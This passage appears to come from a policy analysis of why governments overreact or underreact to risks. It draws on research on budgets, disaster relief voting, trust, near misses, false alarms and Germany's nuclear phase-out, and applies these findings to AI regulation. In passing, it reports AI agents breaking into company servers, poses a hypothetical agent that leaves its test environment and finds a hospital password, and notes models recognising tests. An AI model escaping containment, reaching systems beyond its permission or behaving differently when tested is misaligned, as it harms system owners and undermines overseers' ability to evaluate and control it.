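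This is good evidence that budgets move in lurches, but weaker evidence of overreaction. The researchers pooled many spending categories, and a mixture of steady and volatile programmes can have fat tails even if each programme's changes follow a bell curve. A lurch may also be a late correction. Suppose a problem grows by one unit a year, and a government does nothing until the backlog exceeds four units, then deals with all of it. Its five-unit response in the fifth year looks like panic compared with that year's growth, but it matches the accumulated problem. Jones and Baumgartner's computer simulation of institutional delay works in roughly this way, and it produces lurches without any bandwagon. Real budgets were even more uneven, which Jones and Baumgartner attribute mainly to bandwagons and limits of attention that the simulation left out.

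A strict AI law passed soon after a break-in could therefore be an overreaction to one event or a late response to years of test results. Here neglect leads to later overreaction, the reverse of the cry-wolf cycle. The two patterns could look much alike in a long record of policy, but their remedies differ. Fewer warnings might help with the cry-wolf cycle, whereas early neglect calls for small responses to early signals and institutions that can make them. Jones and Baumgartner think that American government tends to produce longer delays and bigger sudden policy changes because it was designed to prevent overreaction.

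### Disproportion on purpose

The officials in that account are overwhelmed, but other leaders may know what a problem warrants and choose to do more or less. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that overreaction and underreaction can both be deliberate, mostly when leaders are vulnerable to voters. Political scientists used to treat them as errors or unintended results. A leader who wants credit can adopt an opinion that voters already hold and overreact to it, in a field where credit is easy to claim. A leader who wants to avoid blame can underreact, which may later lead to a deliberate overreaction.

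This may produce the same swing that Jones and Baumgartner describe, but better information would not prevent it. An expert panel can help a minister who has overlooked the evidence much more than one who has read it and is thinking about the next election.

In *The implications of the emerging disproportionate policy perspective*, Maor adds that disproportionate policies sometimes work, and describes conditions under which policymakers pursue an effective response and treat its cost as secondary. A central bank that promises unlimited lending during a panic, for example, may stop the panic without lending very much. But if the promise was a good bet when the bank made it, it was proportionate in the sense used here, no matter how extravagant it sounded.

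Daugbjerg and McConnell (2021), in *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*, object that research on disproportionate policy pays too little attention to politics. Leaders perceive threats to themselves as well as to their programmes, and much of what scholars call disproportionate policy "can in fact also be considered proportionate politics". For example, a government might ban a rarely used chatbot two months before an election, after a frightening news story. The ban would be too strong for the harm the chatbot does, but it may be roughly proportionate to the votes the government could lose.

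The idea that governments respond to political threats helps explain why sensible people adopt policies that look foolish, but an analyst who infers the threat from the response will always find that the two match. Testing the idea would require measuring the threat beforehand, perhaps from polls or the number of marginal seats. Even if a ban matches the political threat and saves a minister's job, it can still be an overreaction to the danger.

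### Voters who pay for relief

The leaders Maor describes respond to voters, so it matters which policies voters reward. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares how Americans voted after their government spent money on disaster relief with how they voted after it spent money on preparing for disasters. The study uses county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004, along with federal spending and disaster damage in the three years before each election. It compares each county with itself over time and accounts for national swings.

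Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county raised the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, which works out at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control or emergency planning, had no detectable effect. In line with these rewards, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

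Preparedness appears to have been the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness spending prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total when they included later years and allowed for interest and wear. People often cite the $15 figure without its uncertainty. The standard error of the $7 estimate implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13. Both figures are also averages over past projects, and governments probably choose the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would prevent less damage. Still, even the bottom of the range is more than $1, which supports the conclusion that the government was spending too little.

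Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief spent on collective needs such as clearing debris. They found no evidence that voters favor relief over preparedness because a rescue is more visible than a prevented disaster, although their test was limited. Voters did not reward large preparedness projects any more than small ones, even though large ones should be easier to notice, but the study had no data on media coverage and could not check whether news reports make a difference. There was also little sign that voters forget, since relief three years before an election counted about as much as relief in the final year.

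The study found that collective spending won no votes, which limits what we can learn from it about AI. After a model breaks into a company's servers, a government is more likely to hold hearings or write rules than to send cheques to voters, and rules resemble collective spending. The study does suggest that governments will underinvest in preventing AI accidents, but it gives much less reason to expect that voters will reward them for a dramatic response afterwards.

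Some preparation does seem to win support. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001 attracted "perhaps excessive attention" because passengers could see it. In the late 1990s, the federal government gave selected communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who then held the presidency, gained 1.9% more in those communities than in other counties. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

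A catastrophe can also make people willing to pay for prevention. Experts had called flooding in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, with majorities in favor even in counties that would gain little. Concern faded faster in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of voters called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed and repairs had begun in the meantime, so complacency probably explains only part of the drop.

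### The regulator's invisible victims

Drug regulators are usually unelected, but they too are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, because the first error is much easier to see. If they approve a harmful drug, its victims can be identified and can hire lawyers, and a parliamentary committee can summon the official who signed the approval. If they delay a good drug, people die of a disease they already had, and nobody can say for certain which of them the drug would have saved, so an official who wants to avoid blame will ask for another trial.

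Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives in its first year and a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people before the regulator withdraws it. Another year of trials would show which. On average, immediate approval would save 900 lives and kill 200 people, a net gain of 700 lives. But if the official gives a death from the drug five times as much weight as a death from the delay, the 200 deaths count as 1,000 and outweigh the 900 lives saved. The official therefore waits, and on average 700 more people die than under immediate approval, though these deaths do not appear in any report.

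Patients can correct some of this bias by making themselves visible. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to protest its slow approval of treatments, and the agency later created faster routes to approval. The bias is therefore strongest when the people who would benefit are scattered or don't yet know they will need the drug.

The wish to avoid blame makes drug officials too cautious, but it makes legislators too passive when a product can be sold without approval. A legislator who does nothing has approved nothing, so few people will blame her if the product hurts someone. If she proposes a rule, companies can immediately name the products they would cancel and the staff they would have to hire. But the people the rule would protect are as hard to identify as the patients who needed the delayed drug.

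Some AI systems need a regulator's approval before release, and others don't. In the United States, developers have generally been free to release general-purpose models without approval, so the bias should favour inaction. The dispute over California's SB 1047 fits this pattern because opponents could point to developers who would have to comply, while supporters could not point to anyone the bill had saved. Britain has no general approval requirement either. But an AI system sold as a medical device in the United States needs regulatory clearance, so the bias there should resemble the one for drugs.

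China's approach is closer to drug approval, because companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public. Officials can get into trouble for approving the wrong system. But they may most fear approving one that produces politically embarrassing output, and being strict about that does not make them equally careful about a model that helps someone build a weapon.

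The European Union's AI Act requires checks before certain high-risk systems go on sale, once those duties apply, but the makers carry out many of the checks themselves. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not need a licence before release. A company that checks its own product loses sales when it delays a release, so there is little reason to expect it to be as cautious as a drug regulator.

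### When an event changes the law

An accident changes the legislator's position because the harm the rule addresses now has an identifiable victim. Political scientists call such accidents focusing events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out the most widely used definition, which comes from the political scientist Thomas Birkland. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it harms a particular place or group or reveals that it could be harmed, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events only *potential* focusing events, since nobody can know in advance how much attention one will attract.

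Disasters and other shocking events attract attention more easily than they produce legislation. Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* and found that most of these focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it. The outcome then depends on that contest and on how ready institutions are to act. The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change the law, because the subject is divisive and each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

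DeLeo and colleagues report research in which single events usually did not create an opportunity for change. Opportunities came from repeated experience of the same problem, sometimes including the experience of neighbouring places. Severe events help, and so do sudden ones, partly because the officials responsible can say that nobody could have foreseen them. The opportunity lasts only as long as public and media attention.

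Governments can pass a law after a disaster without having learned from it. Many such laws give more money to existing programmes without any check on whether those programmes work. Others draw attention away from a different danger. According to the research profile *Thomas A. Birkland*, Birkland's later work on Hurricane Katrina found that the turn to homeland security after September 11 had reduced attention to natural hazards. It also found that this shift eroded the government's capacity to manage disasters more than the division of powers between Washington and the states did.

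The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 meet most of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. They were sudden and had identifiable victims, and several came to light within weeks of each other, which should matter more than any single case. They are therefore a fair test of the theory, and the AI bills of 2026 are part of the result. Many other AI risks would not qualify. Models' growing ability to recognise tests, for example, appears only as a slow rise in figures. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even Covid-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, since experts had expected a pandemic and this one unfolded everywhere over many months. Such harms reach the agenda through accumulating statistics, which Jones and Baumgartner's account suggests officials will neglect for a long time.

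### No agreed measure of the right response

An analyst can't say that a government overreacted without knowing what the right response would have been. *Proportionate and disproportionate policy responses to climate change* (Maor, Tosun and Jordan, 2017) defines disproportion as a lack of balance between a policy's costs and its benefits, and between its ends and its means. For AI, the benefit of a precaution depends on how likely the harm was without it, which the two sides disagree about.

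Maor's overview, *Disproportionate policy response*, acknowledges that the concept is "time-bound, context-sensitive and has a problematic counterfactual". A response that looks excessive this year may look modest next year, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. *Incomplete assessments*, which applies the same framework to Covid-19, treats this partly as an advantage. Anyone who uses the framework has to consider both overreaction and underreaction, as well as a broad range of alternative policies and the harm each would have done. This is useful for an inquiry, but the inquiry still has to estimate the effects of those alternatives.

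Jones and Baumgartner study the distribution of many decisions, so they need no view about the right budget for any programme. For the same reason, their method cannot show whether a particular increase was too large. Healy and Malhotra can conclude that the government spent too little on preparedness, because floods and storms recur across thousands of counties and a database records the damage in dollars. No comparable record exists for serious AI accidents, which have been few and unlike one another, and the worst accidents people fear have never happened.

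## Experiments and field studies on bad news, false alarms and near misses

Many explanations of policy depend on how individuals react to news about danger. If voters respond more strongly to bad news than to good, or start ignoring warnings after several false ones, officials who want their votes may do the same. Psychologists and economists have tested these ideas on students, spacecraft engineers, homeowners and people in areas that get tornado warnings. The evidence supports some of the ideas much better than others.

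### Good and bad news about a nuclear plant

The best-known experiment on how people gain and lose trust is in Slovic (1993), *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked 103 people how much each of 45 invented statements about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Some statements were good news, such as careful staff training, and others were bad, such as poor record-keeping. Bad news affected trust more than good news did. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7 and found that the average bad item lowered trust by 4.73 points, while the average good item raised it by 3.07.

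Safe operation did little to raise trust in the managers. Of the 26 items of good news, a year without problems ranked near the bottom and five years without problems ranked in the middle. A local board with the authority to close the plant raised trust most. News that staff had brought a serious accident under control slightly lowered trust, although people could equally have taken it as evidence that the plant's safeguards worked.

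Slovic's explanation resembles the evidence asymmetry, since a day of safe operation is hard to count as an event. Eiser and White tested the explanation by sorting the items into single events and general policies. Bad events changed trust about twice as much as good ones, by 5.10 points against 2.50. The gap was much smaller for policies, at 4.35 against 3.64. In a second experiment with 36 participants, designed to test this difference, the effects of good and bad policies were almost exactly the same size.

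If the nuclear results carry over to AI, an outside inspector with the power to stop a release would do more for public trust than another perfect score on a safety test. A clean test is a good event, the kind of news that affected people least, rather than a standing policy like the inspector. But the participants were predicting their reactions to imaginary news, and such predictions may not be very accurate.

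The asymmetry also appears outside the nuclear industry. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, surveyed 393 student nurses about dangers at work. Open communication about those dangers raised the nurses' trust in risk management, but a lack of communication lowered it more.

Slovic's broader conclusion, that trust takes longer to build than to destroy, is harder to defend. In Britain, public trust in those who manage the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, after a run of bad news, and then rose sharply by 2002. Such surveys cannot isolate the cause, but they show that lost trust sometimes returns within a few years.

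### Who distrusts a reassuring study

*Better Negative than Positive* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2001) examined how people's confidence in a scientific study depends on what it finds, which is more directly related to how they read a safety test than their trust in managers is. In the first of three investigations, people trusted research that indicated a health risk more than research that indicated little risk, however credible the source was. In the second, their confidence grew with the size of the reported risk. In the third, they had more confidence in animal tests that found a food additive harmful than in those that found it harmless.

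Some of this could be sensible, since clean results usually are weaker evidence. But a reader could easily count this weakness twice, by doubting that the study was done properly and then treating its clean result as weak evidence even if it was.

People may trust studies that report harm more than studies that report safety simply because they prefer definite findings. A study that reports harm has usually found something definite, whereas one that reports safety usually has a null result. White, Pahl and colleagues (2003), in *Trust in Risky Messages*, separated the effect of alarm from that of definiteness in an experiment with 235 people. Participants still trusted alarming messages about food additives more, but only those who already disliked additives distrusted the reassuring ones. In a second experiment, 252 people read messages about a vitamin, an additive that most people like.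 They had more confidence in messages that agreed with their existing attitude, and reassuring messages changed their view of the risk more than alarming ones did.

White and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent preference for bad news is a preference for news that confirms what people already think. Nuclear power and food additives were unpopular to begin with, so bad news about them fit people's existing views. Eiser and White describe an experiment that tested this by attributing the same kinds of events to either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, while good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals, which the participants viewed less negatively.

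*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys about the nuclear industry and the food supply in which people's initial trust also influenced how they took new information. According to Eiser and White, good news about nuclear managers mostly persuaded people who already trusted them, while people with little trust found bad news more informative.

Bad news still seems to influence undecided people more than good news does. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. Among those in the middle, negative events had more impact than positive ones.

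A study of a real disaster had similar results. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people living about 16 km from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well.

These results make it unlikely that one AI failure would convert committed optimists or that one clean test would calm committed pessimists. The asymmetry probably pushes mainly undecided people toward alarm. Its effect on policy then depends on how many people are undecided and whether officials need their votes.

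### Rare failures learned from experience or from a report

A daily user of an AI system and a reader of a safety report may form different views of the same risk, even if neither has strong opinions beforehand. Psychologists call the user's way of learning about the risk "experience" and the reader's "description". In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 100 students in Israel chose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of money. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before making one choice that counted.

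The two groups faced identical gambles in six problems, but the share that picked a given option differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points. The table gives the results for four of the problems.

| Choice | Rare outcome | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
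| Win 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| Lose 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |

In every row, the students who sampled acted as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than the students who read the odds did. Those who sampled avoided the gamble when the rare outcome was good and took it when the rare outcome was bad.

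The typical student pressed the buttons only about 15 times, or roughly seven times per button. With so few draws, most people see a rare outcome less often than its true rate implies, or never, while a few see it too often. In this experiment, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected. In the first problem in the table, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the 13 others did.

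Recent draws also influenced choices more than early ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted the final choice 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the first half. This makes people neglect rare events even if they have seen one, because it probably did not happen recently.

Suppose an AI assistant makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 conversations, and each user has 200 conversations a year. About 82% of users will see no errors that year, so the assistant will look perfectly safe to them. The other 18% will see at least one error in 200 conversations, which is at least five times the true rate, and they may well be frightened. But the users who saw no errors outnumber them by more than four to one, and if the error came early in the year, even the frightened users may have relaxed by the end.

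Someone who reads about the same error in a safety report has not also had 200 uneventful conversations with the system. People who learn of a rare event from a description tend to give it more weight than its probability justifies. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents disagree about vaccines for a similar reason. A parent can read that about one child in 14,000 will have a seizure after a particular vaccine, while a doctor who knows the same figure has also watched many children receive it without trouble. The theory therefore predicts complacency among daily users and alarm among people who know the system from reports.

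The experiment supports the complacency half of this prediction better than the alarm half. In the first problem, the gamble lost 3.2 on average, so paying 3 to avoid it was the better choice. Most students who read the odds paid, while most who sampled took the gamble. In the third problem, many students who read the odds turned down a gamble that was slightly better on average. They may have given too much weight to the chance of winning nothing, or they may just have disliked risk.

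The stakes were also tiny, with a largest loss of 64 cents. The rare events had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, and serious AI failures may be far rarer. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, report an average gap of 13.3 percentage points for events with a probability of 5% or less, well below the 36 points in the original experiment. The average gap was 18.7 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, but only 7 when both options were risky. AI policy often involves choosing between two risky options, because delaying a useful system has risks too.

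Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, although some of it remained even when people's samples matched the true odds. This suggests a company can remove much of the bias by pooling its users' experience. A user who has had 200 good conversations knows very little about an error that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, but a company that keeps and checks records of a million conversations should find about a thousand such errors.

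Many people learn about AI from both descriptions and experience. When experimenters tell people the odds and then let them choose repeatedly and see the results, people at first prefer a small certain loss to a small chance of a large one, but they switch to the gamble within a few rounds. Similarly, a manager who reads an alarming report before adopting an AI system may start with strict controls and relax them after a month without incidents, even though that was always the likely result.

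Hertwig and Wulff apply the idea to South Korea. North Korea conducted 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and most South Koreans learned to ignore them. Yet South Korea responded quickly to Covid-19, which many observers attribute to its bad experience with MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015. The two threats differ in many ways, so the comparison is only an illustration, but it suggests that people can grow complacent about one danger without growing complacent about danger in general.

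Descriptions also change as people pass them on. In experiments where each person relayed a message to the next, balanced messages became more negative at each step, especially when the subject was frightening. Showing people the original information again did little to correct this. A legislator who hears about a safety report third-hand may therefore get a more alarming version than the one published.

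### Near misses that count as successes

A near miss could be a useful warning because it exposes a weakness without causing damage. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's 2008 paper, *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people treat near misses as warnings. Participants, including students and NASA staff, evaluated a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a review and had not investigated a possible design flaw.

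All participants read about a manager who made the same decisions, but the outcome varied. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem after launch, and the spacecraft survived only because it happened to be in a favourable position relative to the sun. In a third, the position was unfavourable and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager whose spacecraft survived by luck about as highly as the one whose mission had no problems, and well above the one who lost the spacecraft.

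Dillon and Tinsley also had people decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive, because the risk felt smaller. Near misses therefore push people toward complacency rather than alarm. A few safe trips are weak evidence about the odds of an accident, for the same reason that a few passed safety tests are.

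How people see a near miss can reverse its effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, 2012) covered hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened.

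Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment and finds a password to a hospital's computers, but the password expired the day before. The company could truthfully report that no patient data was lost, or that the data was safe only because the password had expired. Based on these results, readers of the first report would feel safer than they should, and readers of the second would be more likely to ask for better containment. A company that wants to avoid new rules has a reason to prefer the first report, so the effect of a near miss on policy may depend heavily on who describes it.

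These experiments gave participants written scenarios and a few minutes to think about each one. An organisation with a proper investigation team might do better. But the NASA staff were evaluating a decision much like the ones they dealt with at work, and they judged it by its outcome despite their expertise.

### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

The cry-wolf effect is easiest to produce in a laboratory. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, they showed less fear on measures such as heart rate. His 1984 book *Cry Wolf* describes many experiments that show this effect. However, people who are less frightened may still take shelter when a siren sounds.

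In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect decisions. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if untreated roads froze. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice to use salt proved unnecessary. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

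American tornado warnings are the best test outside the laboratory, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the local false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference), tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, after the researchers allowed for other differences between the tornadoes.

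These effects are large, and the outcome, unlike a trust rating, is undoubtedly important. But the study did not record how people responded to warnings. Tornadoes may also be harder to detect in places with many false alarms, or people there may be in more danger for reasons the data did not capture.

In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The false-alarm rate in people's county did not predict whether they took protective action or what they believed the rate to be. People generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

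Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, while Lim, Liu and Egnoto relied on people's own accounts of what they do, which may overstate how careful they are. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Joseph Trainor and colleagues surveyed people and found, like Lim's group, that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict the rate people perceived. Unlike Lim's group, they found that people took less protective action where the actual rate was higher, so the difference between actual and perceived rates does not resolve the disagreement. People might respond to false alarms without keeping count of them, for example by copying neighbours who have stopped going to the basement.

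The burden of complying should also matter, because a family that loses ten minutes in a basement has less reason to resent a false alarm than one that drives 200 miles and pays for a hotel. The evidence for this is thin, however. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents who had been ordered to evacuate for two hurricanes in the same summer. They found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time, even though evacuation is expensive.

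The evidence that an explanation helps is better. In *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, White and Eiser (2006) asked people how various events would change their trust in those who manage a risk. Eiser and White describe a nuclear example in which 64 participants considered eight events. The events varied in whether the managers judged a situation dangerous or safe, whether they were right, and whether they were open about it. In one event, a manager shut down the plant and warned local residents, but the alarm had come from a faulty warning system.

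This openly admitted false alarm raised trust more than an open and correct warning did. A false alarm that managers concealed from residents barely changed trust. Trust fell by far the most when managers missed a real danger and then hid their mistake, and it fell much less when they admitted the miss. Overall, whether managers had judged the danger correctly made no significant difference to trust, because people gave them so much credit for caution.

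The experiments tested only one false alarm at a time, and Eiser and White expect that the public would lose patience after several in a row. They also doubt that the result extends to every kind of risk. A police officer who shoots an innocent person after mistaking him for a suicide bomber has also raised a false alarm, but people are unlikely to trust the officer more because of it. An AI company that delays a release because of a suspected danger, and then explains why the suspicion was wrong, is more like the nuclear managers. A government that mistakenly bans a widely used product does more harm to others, so it may be more like the police officer.

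One or two false alarms seem unlikely to make people ignore later warnings, at least if those who raised the false alarms are open about what happened. A high rate of false alarms over many years may make people ignore warnings, and the tornado deaths suggest that the damage could be serious. The alternation described earlier, in which one harmless scare leads directly to complacency, would require a stronger effect than most of these studies found.

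### How long a flood sells insurance

A simpler reason for alternation is that people forget. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher used American flood insurance to measure how quickly this happens. Insurance is a good measure because it is a precaution that people must keep paying for. In the year after a flood, the number of policies in the affected community rose by about 9%. It then fell steadily, returning to its earlier level about nine years after the flood.

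One flood usually changes the long-run chance of another very little, so a household that had already judged the risk correctly would have little reason to change its mind. Gallagher found that the pattern fits people who learn reasonably from floods but forget the older ones or never knew about them. As in the budgets that Jones and Baumgartner studied, the surge in insurance may be a late correction. The later decline was a return to complacency if too few people had insurance before the flood, but if most already had enough cover, the surge was the mistake.

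News of a flood also led people to buy more insurance. People in communities that had not flooded, but that shared a television market with one that had, did so at about a third of the rate in flooded communities. So a description does not always alarm people more than experience does. Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read about a rare event with people who mostly hadn't experienced it. Flooded homeowners had lived through the event and reacted more strongly than people who saw it on the news.

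Some of the rise in insurance purchases in flooded places may be due to a rule that recipients of certain federal disaster aid must buy flood insurance. That rule is unlikely to explain purchases in communities where nobody needed the aid. The decline was gradual and happened without a series of false alarms, so it is not a cry-wolf effect.

### Legislatures and companies

Most of these findings concern people who decide alone, quickly and for small stakes. Legislatures and companies have staff, meetings and records, which can correct or preserve an individual's mistake.

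Legislators seldom test AI systems themselves and mostly learn about failures from briefings, hearings and newspapers. This puts them in the same position as the students who read the odds, and often a worse one, because a news story may leave the odds out. Individual legislators should therefore be prone to alarm. But Jones and Baumgartner showed that institutions delay the response to a weak signal, so many alarmed legislators may still produce no law. Party loyalty could have a similar effect, since members with settled views will interpret a new incident the way Poortinga and Pidgeon's committed respondents interpreted news about genetically modified food.

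The near-miss findings apply more easily to companies, because companies promote and reward managers partly by results, and a manager who releases a model without enough testing will usually get a good result. If several managers take the same risk, the lucky ones are also more likely to be promoted, which selects for risk-taking even if nobody's beliefs change. A company could counter this by reviewing the decisions behind its successful releases as well as its failures, although a busy company has little incentive to investigate a success.

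Homeowners who forget a disaster may let their insurance lapse, but a law usually stays in force until someone repeals it. A law passed at the height of public concern can therefore last long after the concern has gone, whether or not it was proportionate. Budgets and inspections are more like insurance, because they need new money every year. After an AI incident, a legislature might pass a strict rule and keep it on the books while gradually cutting the staff who enforce it, so that the statute would still look like a sign of alarm even though enforcement had become complacent.

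The tornado studies are the hardest to apply to AI. People in tornado country hear many warnings from one public forecaster with no commercial interest, and they know within the hour whether each was right. AI warnings come from companies, academics and campaigners with different interests, and many give no date for the harm. A warning without a date never clearly becomes a false alarm, so it may lose less credibility than a failed tornado warning. It may also never gain credibility, because people cannot see when the forecaster was right and have to judge the warning by who gave it.

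In another experiment by White and Eiser, participants trusted a doctor much less after the doctor wrongly judged a situation safe. Their trust in doctors in general also fell, though by less. If people treat AI developers the same way, a company that hides a failure would also make the public less willing to believe its competitors' clean results.

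## Technologies where visible failures pushed policy too far

Experiments can show how individuals react to alarming news, but they can't show whether a government's reaction did more good than harm. That requires estimating what would have happened under a different policy. Researchers have done this most carefully for nuclear power after March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan.

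### Germany closes its reactors

Before the accident, Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from 17 reactors, and the government had recently extended the lives of the newer ones into the 2030s. Within days of the tsunami, it took eight older reactors offline. An estimated 250,000 people protested against nuclear power in the following weeks. By the end of May, the government had decided to keep those eight closed and shut the others by 2022. The last three ran until April 2023.

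The German reactors themselves had not changed. The country's Reactor Safety Commission reviewed them that spring and found them fairly robust, although some of the oldest had little protection against aircraft crashes. An ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020), nobody carried out a cost-benefit assessment to support the decision.

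In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) later estimated how much each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017 to predict a plant's output from electricity demand, weather, fuel costs and the plant's own features. They treated each border connection as a plant that produced imports. They then ran the model twice for every hour from 2010 to 2017, first with the demand that the remaining plants actually had to meet, and then with that demand minus the power that the closed reactors would have supplied. The difference between the runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

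The closures removed about 53 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear power a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and imports, gas and lignite (a dirtier coal) replaced most of the rest. Carbon dioxide emissions from German power plants rose by 13%, and the extra local air pollution killed an estimated 1,100 people a year. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, including the $8.7 billion at which they valued those deaths.

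The total depends heavily on a few assumptions. Valuing a life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million lowers it to $6.4 billion. A second method, which used readings from pollution monitors near the plants, put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion. Jarvis and colleagues also assumed that the closed reactors would have run at 80% of capacity, or about 6.7 gigawatts for the first eight. In their simpler before-and-after comparison, nuclear output fell by only about 5 gigawatts in March 2011, partly because two of the eight had been almost idle since 2007. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gives a lower range, €3 billion to €8 billion a year. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) adds that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost power after Jarvis and colleagues allowed for faster investment in renewable energy.

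The benefit of the closures was avoiding accidents and nuclear waste. At a typical estimate of $3 per megawatt-hour, this benefit is worth about $0.2 billion a year, and at ten times that estimate, it is worth $2 billion. But a defender of the phase-out can reasonably object that an average doesn't capture the rare catastrophe that people wanted to avoid.

Jarvis and colleagues answer by calculating how likely the catastrophe would have to be to justify the phase-out. They assume that the phase-out brought the closures forward by ten years and therefore reduced nuclear output over 21 years. At $12 billion a year, it would cost about $250 billion. The highest estimate for the cost of Fukushima is about $750 billion, so the phase-out would be worth its cost only if Germany would otherwise have had at least a one-in-three chance of such an accident in that time. Using the low end of the published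 range for the phase-out's cost lowers this to roughly one in ten. A study they cite puts the chance of another accident on Fukushima's scale somewhere in the world at 50% within 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so even the 60-year figure implies a chance of only about 1% there over 21 years. Even a very risk-averse government could therefore conclude that the phase-out wasn't worth its cost.

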